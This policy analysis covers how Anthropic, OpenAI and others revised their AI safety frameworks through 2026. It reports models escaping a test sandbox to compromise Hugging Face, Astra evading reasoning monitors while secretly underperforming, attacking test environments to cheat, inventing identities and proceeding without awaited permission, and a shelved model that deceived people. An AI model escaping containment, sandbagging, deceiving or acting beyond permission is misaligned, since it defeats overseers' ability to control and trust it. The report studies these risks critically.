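Anthropic also argues that some protections are beyond any single company. Its example is Security Level 5, the highest on RAND's scale, which is meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model when they make it a top priority. RAND considers this level "currently not possible" and thinks it will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its old promise by defining its future safety levels loosely enough to meet easily, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

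RAND's statement about Level 5 is a good reason not to promise that level, but a weaker reason for moving Level 4 into the recommendations. The old policy had treated Level 4 as a requirement for more capable models, and the new one recommends roughly that level for AI research and for novel weapons. RAND's statement doesn't show that Level 4 is impossible, though Anthropic may well find it too expensive to reach alone.

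An if-then commitment also still applies when the safeguard is difficult to achieve. If nobody can yet protect a model from theft, a developer that took the original promise at face value would wait until somebody could. Anthropic's argument depends on its claim that waiting while other developers continue would do more harm than good.

GovAI thought Anthropic could have promised more without risking its position. GovAI suggested committing a minimum number of staff or amount of money to the Roadmap's goals, or requiring board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level. These suggestions are hard to dismiss because none depends on what competitors do.

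### A costly threshold is tempting to deny

According to GovAI's account of the reasoning, Anthropic also worried about its own incentives. If crossing a threshold forces a company to adopt very expensive safeguards, or to stop, the people judging the evidence have a reason to decide that no model has crossed it. This is probably the best of the three arguments, because the tests for AI research and novel weapons leave a lot of room for judgement, and the company makes that judgement itself.

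What happened next fits the argument. Under the 2025 policy, an acceleration like the one Anthropic announced in November would have required much stronger security. Anthropic might have been slower to announce it if the announcement could have halted its work, though there is no way to check. (It had also been honest about an expensive threshold before, when it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.)

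Reducing what a developer must do when a model crosses a threshold is only one way to get an honest answer about whether it has crossed. Anthropic could also have let someone else decide. Reducing those requirements also makes the finding less useful, because people rely on a threshold for what happens after a model crosses it.

GovAI described three choices. Anthropic could keep the promise and actually pause, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. GovAI preferred the last because it thought an honest account of a company's limits was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. Its first reaction had been negative, but it came to see the change more favourably, partly because it had never thought a pause likely. Its argument concerns Anthropic's honesty, and an explanation doesn't replace what people who had believed the promise lost. GovAI itself feared that other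 companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, made a harsher case in October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists nine of his complaints, including that version 3.0 abandons Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about the risk. Calvin also objected that Anthropic's separate document for meeting legal requirements contains no binding commitments about models used inside the company.

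Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility. He listed several costly safety measures Anthropic had taken in the previous year, such as its strong biology filters and its support for California's SB-53, and argued that a company has far more influence on its competitors when it is at the frontier. This record is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, but weaker evidence that it would give up its place at the frontier, since Amodei's strategy depends on staying there.

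Cotra (2026) noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported slowing reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and reward, after models misbehaved in a series of incidents. This is partial evidence that a company may slow down without a rule requiring it, though the company still decides how much to slow down and when to speed up again.

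### A threshold for misaligned AI

Version 3.0 added a threshold for AI systems that could do serious damage from inside an organisation. Anthropic first called it "high-stakes sabotage opportunities" and later renamed it "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". A misaligned system pursues goals its developer did not intend.

A system meets the threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, it is moderately able to pursue goals by itself and hide what it is doing, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that would permanently and substantially raise the chance of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic thinks systems are most likely to meet the threshold first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

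This threshold, unlike the weapons thresholds, depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. If one company uses a model to draft emails and another uses the same model to run its training and check its safety tests, only the second company might cross the threshold. A developer could also cross it by giving an existing model more access.

Anthropic promises to describe these systems, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports. It recommends that developers go further and make a strong argument that the models will not commit such sabotage. At first, the argument can rest on the models' limited abilities. As the models improve, developers will need other evidence, such as restrictions on what models can change, close monitoring, and tests of whether they tend to deceive people.

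Anthropic had practised writing sabotage risk reports before the threshold existed. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models that Anthropic had deployed by that summer. It found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of a misaligned model acting in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with reviews by its own staff and by METR. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote another report for Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version and a revision that Anthropic sent it on 3 March.

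### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic published its first Risk Report with version 3.0 and another on 14 August, which covered the period to 15 July. Constantin reported that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" between the two reports. Anthropic also disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, that it did not plan to release. The public might not have heard of that model under the old system, in which Anthropic published a safety document for each launch.

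The August report argues for the rating at length. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use in secret, that the misalignment it knows about should cause little harm, and that severe misalignment it has not noticed is very unlikely to affect a model's behaviour broadly. If a model did misbehave, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe, though it is less confident when the misalignment is both hidden and widespread.

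Anthropic bases its claim about hidden, widespread misalignment on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained the current models, and tests of those models. It considers some of these reasons only moderately strong alone. Together they can support a stronger conclusion, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong and fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. If a model that recognises tests can defeat both, that chance may be close to 10%. Anthropic lists models' ability to recognise tests among the limitations of its argument, as well as possible sudden changes in a model's abilities or tendencies as it grows.

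The report also disclosed mistakes. Mowshowitz lists several in *Anthropic Risk Report*, including training directly on misaligned behaviour while making a production model, and leaving unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic had also graded models' written reasoning during training, which could teach a model to write reasoning that scores well and would make that reasoning less useful to people who monitor it. Along with the missing filters on contractors' chats, these disclosures are some of the best evidence that Risk Reports can give the public information that a threshold alone would not.

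### METR's review of October 2026

On 20 October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed that section of the August report. The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training.

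They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on some examples the company had left out of the public version.

This kind of agreement becomes outdated as models improve. A model that can't carry out a complicated sabotage plan is fairly safe whatever its goals are, but the next model may be able to carry one out. If the methods can't detect a higher risk, a later report could repeat the same verdict when it is no longer true. METR's doubts about the methods therefore matter more for future decisions than its agreement about the July models.

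Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. It removed nothing, and METR made only small changes after hearing its comments. Anthropic's willingness to let such criticism appear counts in its favour, but because it could have blocked this review, readers may wonder whether it has blocked others.

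Slow reviews are another difficulty. METR published its opinion 67 days after the August report and its review of the section on AI research 83 days after. When the policy requires a review, Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days. The February report had the same problem. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but not Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had since announced. METR also objected in that review that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

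Anthropic has since given METR much closer access. Amodei had promised in September to embed outside evaluators in the company, comparing them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, reported that six METR staff could now use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic could not veto the publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still remove confidential information. For its November assessment of AI research, METR was allowed to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

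Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that this would not be enough, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's rules for reviewers exclude relatives, partners and housemates but not friends. METR has shown that it is willing to disagree with Anthropic by publishing its doubts. But it lacks the legal powers of a bank supervisor, so if Anthropic stopped cooperating, METR could only publish what it knows and leave.

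## 2026: the cybersecurity thresholds are reached

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop at a threshold, but OpenAI still had one for models it rated Critical. OpenAI had never given a model that rating, but in August it found that it might have to because of how well a new model, Astra, could hack.

OpenAI's framework has two cybersecurity thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit attackers, by automating either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and use of security flaws. OpenAI must protect such a model against misuse before releasing it, and must guard against misbehaviour by the model itself before using it on a large scale internally. The High threshold for biology doesn't require the second safeguard.

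OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It had placed an earlier programming model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, below that level but expected other models to reach it soon. In a post, chief executive Sam Altman called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026). But OpenAI was applying the rating as a precaution, and wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. It later rated GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, High as well.

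### A restriction without a threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cybersecurity. Yet on 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, largely because of the model's hacking ability. In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic wrote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the reasons. In a few weeks, the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, security flaws unknown to the software's makers. It found some in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic said that the model had found nearly all of these flaws, and worked out how to exploit many of them, without human steering. The company expected other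 developers to have similar models before long, including some who might not be careful with them.

Anthropic therefore wanted to give defenders a head start. It offered the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

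This is a better case for delay than OpenAI had with GPT-2, because the makers of a browser can fix a flaw in it, while no manufacturer could fix the problem of convincing fake text. The value of a head start depends on how quickly developers fix the flaws, and progress has been slow. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, about 4% of the total, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

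Without a threshold, Anthropic could act on what it had found instead of what it had predicted years earlier. But no rule would have stopped it from releasing the model, and it published no test for ending the restriction. It said only that it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and that it planned to test those safeguards on a less capable model. It then released its next such model to the public as Fable 5, with cybersecurity tasks blocked, and to a small number of trusted partners as Mythos 5, without those blocks. In October it opened three tiers of access to security professionals who apply.

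Anthropic first gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, with a new list of thresholds, took effect the same day. Anthropic may not have known then how well the model could hack, but it has since amended the policy four times without adding a cybersecurity threshold.

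### The test that became an attack

In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted software, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. The models had been running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra was not one of the models involved.

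OpenAI later tested the safeguards it had been using in its public products and concluded that they would have prevented the incident. That is only partly reassuring, because testers turn such safeguards off to find out what a model can do. A hacking test can become a real attack if the test environment fails to contain the model, whereas asking a model questions about biological viruses in a test harms nobody.

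The framework had not dealt with this well. It required protection against misbehaviour by a High model before "large-scale internal deployment", but a model may be tested well before that. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) admitted that the company had mainly monitored internal coding agents and its main training runs, and had not monitored every run that used tools.

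After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its own guardrails prevented behaviour that might require such a pause. But Cotra noted that Anthropic has also reported slowing reinforcement learning after its models misbehaved.

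### Twenty-seven days in August

OpenAI had meanwhile been testing Astra. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out that the model was Critical, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules |
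| 18 August | Described the earlier two-week pause, and said that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical, and its safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability. The threshold had a smaller effect than the headlines suggested. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* linked the two-week pause to Astra, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes it to the Hugging Face incident, which would have called for a response even without thresholds in the framework.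 The threshold did lead to the further restrictions on Astra itself, including monitoring of all its tool use.

OpenAI made the announcement of 7 August before its protections were in place, and the announcement obliged it to hold back some of its work. Declaring the model Critical on 1 September had far fewer drawbacks, because OpenAI announced in the same post that the model was nearly ready to release.

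### Did Astra meet the definition?

Under OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to produce working zero-day exploits, for flaws of every severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. An exploit is a way of using a flaw to attack a system, and a hardened system has extra protection. The second is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets", given only a general goal.

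OpenAI did not say which part Astra had met, but its plain-language summary follows the first part. OpenAI's evidence, most of it in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), included the following:

| Test | Astra's result | How it bears on the definition |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome | 100% | Shows skill at attack, but not with unknown flaws |
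| OpenAI's newer version: 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends | 31.5%, and two zero-days found along the way | Better evidence of skill, and some of finding unknown flaws |
| A widely used browser | Took control of the computer beyond the browser | A zero-day exploit in one hardened system |
| The core of a hardened operating system | Went from an ordinary account to full control | The same, in a second system |
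| Sandbox Bench: 22 programs like those OpenAI uses internally | Broke 10; all but one of the 22 flaws were zero-days | Shows breadth, but other protections surround these programs in practice |
| FrontierCyber: 226 challenges by the security company Irregular | Solved 86 | Zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but no successful attack on a fully hardened target |
| CyScenarioBench: 10 long attacks, also by Irregular | Completed 9 at least once, and 59% of attempts on average | Closest to the second part, though in a simulation |

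The perfect score on ExploitBench is the weakest of these results. OpenAI thought the score was probably too high because Astra had seen some of the old flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded by recalling a different one.

OpenAI built the newer version to avoid this problem. The score fell from 100% to 31.5%, but OpenAI seems to have scored the two tests differently. In the first, a flaw counted in full if any of five attempts succeeded. The second score is presumably an average over many attempts, because 31.5% of 20 flaws is not a whole number. If Astra had a 31.5% chance on every attempt at every flaw, at least one of five attempts would succeed 85% of the time (1 − 0.685⁵). The real figure would be lower because some flaws are much harder than others, but memory probably accounts for less of the gap than it first appears.

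The browser and operating system tests are the best evidence, because OpenAI's experts set Astra a goal and then watched without giving it ideas. Astra broke the operating system within 12 hours. It broke the browser in 29 hours, but the experts then found they had given it a version that lacked some of the usual protections. They asked it to try the official version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. A strict reader might call that request human intervention, though the experts gave no guidance on how to proceed.

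The "many" requirement is harder to satisfy. OpenAI described full attacks on one browser and one operating system. Irregular's results cover other kinds of product, but they also contain the main evidence against the rating. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that most of Irregular's medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and that Astra solved none of the seven hardest. Irregular may also have meant something stricter by "fully hardened" than OpenAI meant by "hardened".

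OpenAI could have used this as a reason to rate Astra below Critical. It deserves credit for rating the model Critical anyway, which was sensible because Astra had already broken into two well-protected products.

Outsiders still can't tell from the decision where the line is. On 22 September OpenAI released a cheaper model, GPT-6 Sol, and rated it High but not Critical. GPT-6 Sol scored 5.5% on the newer version of ExploitBench, far below Astra. But on a test of finding flaws in browser software, Astra scored 85.4% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.1%, though only Astra was rated Critical. OpenAI based its ratings on all the evidence together and did not name a score on any test that would make a model Critical.

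It is also unclear whether Astra was the first model to reach this level of ability. In April, Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found flaws in every major operating system and browser with little or no human help. That comes close to the first part of OpenAI's definition, but nobody applied the definition to Mythos Preview. If the two companies had shared a threshold, the public might have learned five months earlier that a model had reached it.

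### A promise to write a standard

The Critical threshold had existed since 2023, but OpenAI had put off deciding most of what it would do if a model reached it. For a model that is Critical in cybersecurity, version 2 of the framework commits OpenAI only to halting development until it has specified protections that would meet "a Critical standard".

The framework has no such standard. Its appendix lists possible safeguards and required security practices, but only for High models. For Critical models, OpenAI wrote that its approach would have to withstand malicious people and a misaligned model, and that the safeguards had to reduce the risk sufficiently during development as well as after release. OpenAI expected "to further update this Preparedness Framework" before any model reached that level.

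OpenAI worked out the details after the Hugging Face incident and Astra's test results.

| | In version 2 of the framework | Added in July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Sandboxes and limited internet access, as examples for High models | Stronger sandboxes, and networks designed so that one break-in does not give access to the internet |
| Monitoring | An AI monitor for agents, as an example for High models | Monitors on all uses of Astra with tools, with staff on call |
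| Protection of the weights | Encryption and strict access, for High models | More encryption and tighter access for Astra |
| Alignment | Types of argument that OpenAI might make | Tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely |
| Time allowed to respond | Not specified | 30 minutes for an alert, and 30 more to rule out a false alarm or pause the work |

So the company already knew which kinds of protection it would need, and most of the later measures are stronger forms of examples it had listed. But it had not decided how strong the protections had to be, and their strength determines how long a halt lasts and how much it costs.

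The time limits are an example of what can be settled in advance, since OpenAI could have published one in 2025 without knowing anything about Astra. In the worst case, a model could continue for about an hour after the monitors first detected a problem. Astra took up to 12 hours to break the operating system, so an hour should be short enough to interrupt a similar attack, though perhaps not a faster one. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers.

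OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new rules and continued the rest. On 18 August, a significant number of training and testing jobs were still waiting. The framework allows this partial pause because OpenAI had found on 7 August only that it could not rule out Astra having reached the threshold, and because the promise to halt lasts only until the company has specified a standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself and can do so quickly. The public has seen descriptions of the new measures but no document that sets out what a Critical standard requires, so it can't check whether OpenAI wrote the standard first and then judged the safeguards against it.

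OpenAI had expected to update its Preparedness Framework before releasing a Critical model. In May, in a separate document on its legal duties, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. On 18 August it said that the framework would have to evolve to cover training as well as release, which eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported as a complete rewrite. No revised framework appears to have come out by early December, so OpenAI released its first Critical model under the existing one, which it had already called too narrow.

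### OpenAI's case for releasing Astra

OpenAI had to show that people could not use Astra for serious attacks and that Astra would not carry one out by itself. It concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, the wording its framework uses, but did not quantify the risk that remained.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests and added classifiers as a second layer of protection against misuse. On a set of prompts written to trick earlier models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would not stop a determined attacker, so the classifiers matter a great deal. If each prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Four outside companies attacked the model with all its safeguards on, and none found a jailbreak that met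 OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated attacks did find new jailbreaks, which the company then took steps to block.

OpenAI also limited who could use Astra's full hacking ability. The model completed 2.4% of requests to write a sample exploit in its ordinary form and 92% for members of Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted security workers. Defenders need such samples to prove that a flaw is real and to decide which flaws to fix first. Because the programme relies mostly on vetting to prevent misuse, a criminal who took over a member's account would get much of the help that the safeguards withhold from everyone else. OpenAI included stolen accounts in its threat model and required individual members to turn on stronger account security.

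The restrictions disadvantage everyone outside the programme. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged they would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix their own systems. OpenAI warned that the monitors might interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

To limit the danger from the model itself, OpenAI relied on better alignment and monitoring. It recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident by giving models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat, which was to attack the systems around the test. Without its safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this 56% of the time, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own staff, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

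These are large improvements, but they depend on Astra behaving the same way when it isn't being tested. In the staff simulation, it showed signs of suspecting a test in about 9% of cases, compared with 2.6% for Sol. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how the incident test related to Astra's training, and added that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

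A more serious weakness is that the monitoring relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI admitted in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told the models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and hide that they were doing so, a monitor that read their reasoning caught Sol nearly every time and Astra less than 11% of the time. OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried to underperform secretly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The UK AI Security Institute found that, without writing down any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while Sol could solve only those that take a person about 4 minutes.

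This matters for thresholds as well as for safety in use, because a model that can hide its ability could make findings wrong, such as OpenAI's conclusion from the same round of tests that Astra was below Critical in biology and below High in AI research. OpenAI had no sign that Astra had hidden its ability without being told to. When testers told it only that someone was monitoring its reasoning, the monitor worked about as well as before.

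OpenAI also disclosed smaller gaps. The monitors run alongside the model, so it may do harm before they step in, and for some kinds of access they can raise an alarm but can't stop the work. Socket, a software security company, complained in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the least flattering results. In outside tests described in the system card, Astra attempted simulated attacks on people who maintain open-source software, invented false identities, and sometimes asked for permission and then went ahead without an answer.

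OpenAI's case is fairly strong on misuse by the general public, because it had several layers of protection and outsiders had attacked them in combination. The case is weaker on misbehaviour by the model, because the main evidence comes from tests that the model may recognise, and the monitors meant to catch what those tests miss had become less reliable.

### The model that failed on alignment

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reported on 28 September that the company had abandoned the plan. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

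No capability threshold required this decision. A model that is no better at hacking than its predecessor can still be more dangerous if it is more likely to hack without permission. But the decision is connected to the Critical rating. OpenAI had argued that Astra was safe to release partly because it was OpenAI's best-aligned model so far, and it could hardly make the same argument for an equally capable model that behaved worse.

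The episode is some of the best evidence that OpenAI will give up a planned release for safety reasons. But the company has not published the standard GPT-6.1 failed to meet, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether a later model has passed. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after the report. That month, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

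### The US government's line

Developers were no longer the only ones deciding when to hold a model back. A presidential order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the US government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argued that the result was a licensing system in practice, whatever the order said.

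Unlike a company's framework, a government can stop a developer that disagrees, and the developer can't rewrite the rule when one of its models comes near it. A government could also apply the same line to every company, which would remove the excuse that a competitor is less careful. But companies and the public can rely on such a line only if they know where it is. In early November, officials were still refusing to release information about the administration's AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). OpenAI's definition of Critical is vague in places, but anyone can read it and argue about whether Astra met it. When OpenAI delayed Astra in August, a White House official told Axios only that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans.

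## How often the thresholds moved, and in which direction

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have published 17 numbered versions of their frameworks since September 2023. Four were first versions and 13 were revisions. Anthropic made eight of the revisions, Google DeepMind three, and OpenAI and Meta one each.

### The counting rule

A revision is a new version number on a company's main framework, compared with the version just before it. Companion documents don't count, and neither do edits that leave the version number unchanged. A revision can change four things:

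- **Capability:** the abilities or harms that count as dangerous.
- **Test:** how and when the company looks for them, and who sees or reviews the evidence.
- **Response:** what the company must do when a model reaches the line.
- **Rivals:** any rule that depends on what other developers do.

A change is "more" if it adds an obligation for the company, "less" if it removes one, and "both" if it does both. When a new promise replaces an old one, the comparison is between those two promises. A change is "clarified" if the company's obligations stay the same, and "unclear" if the company names a change without giving its direction.

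The last column of the table shows how close the company's models were to any line in its framework, based on what the company disclosed at about that time. "Near" means that the company couldn't rule out that a model had reached a line, that it expected a model to reach one soon, or that a model had set off an early warning.

The first versions came out on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic), 18 December 2023 (OpenAI), 17 May 2024 (Google DeepMind) and 3 February 2025 (Meta).

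| Revision | Capability | Test | Response | Rivals | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, 15 Oct 2024 | Both: self-replication demoted, AI research added | Both: burden of proof reversed, longer intervals | Less: looser safeguard rules | Less: wider exception for careless rivals | Far |
| Anthropic 2.1, 31 Mar 2025 | More: state weapons programmes added | Less: next level's tests no longer due early | Clarified | – | Near |
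| Anthropic 2.2, 14 May 2025 | – | – | Less: more insiders excluded | – | Near |
| Anthropic 3.0, 24 Feb 2026 | Both: nuclear weapons out, sabotage in | Both: compute trigger out, Risk Reports in | Less: promise to pause out | Both: delay depends on rivals, effort to match their safeguards | Near or past |
| Anthropic 3.1, 2 Apr 2026 | Less: harder reading of "double" | Unclear: use of staff feedback | Clarified | – | Near |
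| Anthropic 3.2, 29 Apr 2026 | – | More: trust can demand outside review | – | – | Near |
| Anthropic 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Both: novel weapons line needs less harm, more ability | Unclear: updates between reports | – | – | Near |
| Anthropic 3.4, 8 Jul 2026 | Less: extra condition for AI research | Both: redactions disclosed, fewer staff see full report | – | – | Near |
| OpenAI 2, 15 Apr 2025 | Less: persuasion, nuclear weapons and self-replication out | Less: compute trigger out | Both: Safeguards Reports in, fixed release score out | Less: may relax if a rival does | Near |
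| Google DeepMind 2.0, 4 Feb 2025 | Both: self-replication out, deceptive AI in | Less: "regularly" replaces fixed interval | Both: security levels in, weaker pause | Less: may depend on rivals | Unknown |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, 22 Sep 2025 | Both: manipulation in, deceptive AI only illustrative | Both: clearer timing, looser methods | Both: explicit pause out, security condition in | Both: one clause out, another in | Near |
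| Google DeepMind 3.1, 17 Apr 2026 | More: lower levels added | Both: new assessments, exception for small releases | More: stronger security | – | Near |
| Meta 2, 7 Apr 2026 | More: wider definitions, loss of control added | More: report for every frontier release | Less: automatic pause out | More: comparison with a world without AI | Far on loss of control, otherwise unknown |

The totals are:

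| | More | Less | Both | Clarified or unclear | Revisions affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 11 |
| Test | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| Response | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Rivals | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| All | 7 | 13 | 15 | 4 | 39 |

Another reader would probably code a few cells differently. For example, Anthropic called its April definition of AI research mostly a clarification, but the table counts it as "less" because Anthropic chose the reading that is harder to meet.

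The companies changed their tests most often, but only slightly more often than they changed the capability levels at which a model counts as dangerous. They raised and lowered those levels equally often. When they changed what they had to do about a dangerous model, they usually required less of themselves.

Anthropic also began revising its framework more often. It took almost 13 months to make its first revision, but made five between February and July 2026. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of frameworks, lists the same nine versions and none after July.

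OpenAI may be next, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) added that OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible for the framework in July, and that outside organisations would help revise it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported at the end of September that the company was still working on a framework for its new training safeguards.

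### How other counts differ

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tracked individual commitments through 12 revisions by seven companies. Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section.

That percentage looks much worse than the table, partly because Zhu codes a change that goes both ways as a weakening. It also leaves out 173 new commitments. Counting them all as strengthenings would lower the share of weakenings to 48%. But a promise to publish another report doesn't make up for a dropped promise to pause, so neither percentage measures how much protection the companies added or removed.

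The two counts also cover different revisions. Zhu did not trace Google DeepMind's first revision or five of Anthropic's smaller ones, including the two that redefined the novel-weapons and AI research lines in May and July 2026. Where the counts overlap, they agree that Google DeepMind and Meta are the exceptions. In Zhu's data, weakenings made up 30 of 32 changes to existing commitments at OpenAI and 56 of 60 in Anthropic's version 3.0, but 6 of 16 in Google DeepMind's latest version and 11 of 24 in Meta's.

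Zhu mainly examined whether readers could learn about the changes from the companies' announcements and changelogs. For 30% of the changes they could not, and for another 34% the company named the general area without explaining what had changed. In 2023, for instance, Anthropic promised to pause whenever it could not meet its safety requirements in time. Version 2.0 instead let it use interim measures to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and Zhu found no mention of this in the changelog. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to test its models. It made such testing discretionary in 2025, and none of the 12 items in its changelog mentions the change.

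Companies did not clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. This gap nearly disappears if vague mentions count as disclosure, so it is only modest evidence that companies are less open about weakenings. The figures are also less certain because Claude models did much of the work of classifying the changes, and no second person repeated it independently.

Some changes don't appear in version numbers. By 28 March 2025, Meta had replaced the file containing its first framework with a different text under the same number, 1.1. According to Zhu, the new text no longer covered models that only matched the best existing ones. Zhu's records date that version to February 2025, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) gives 14 July.

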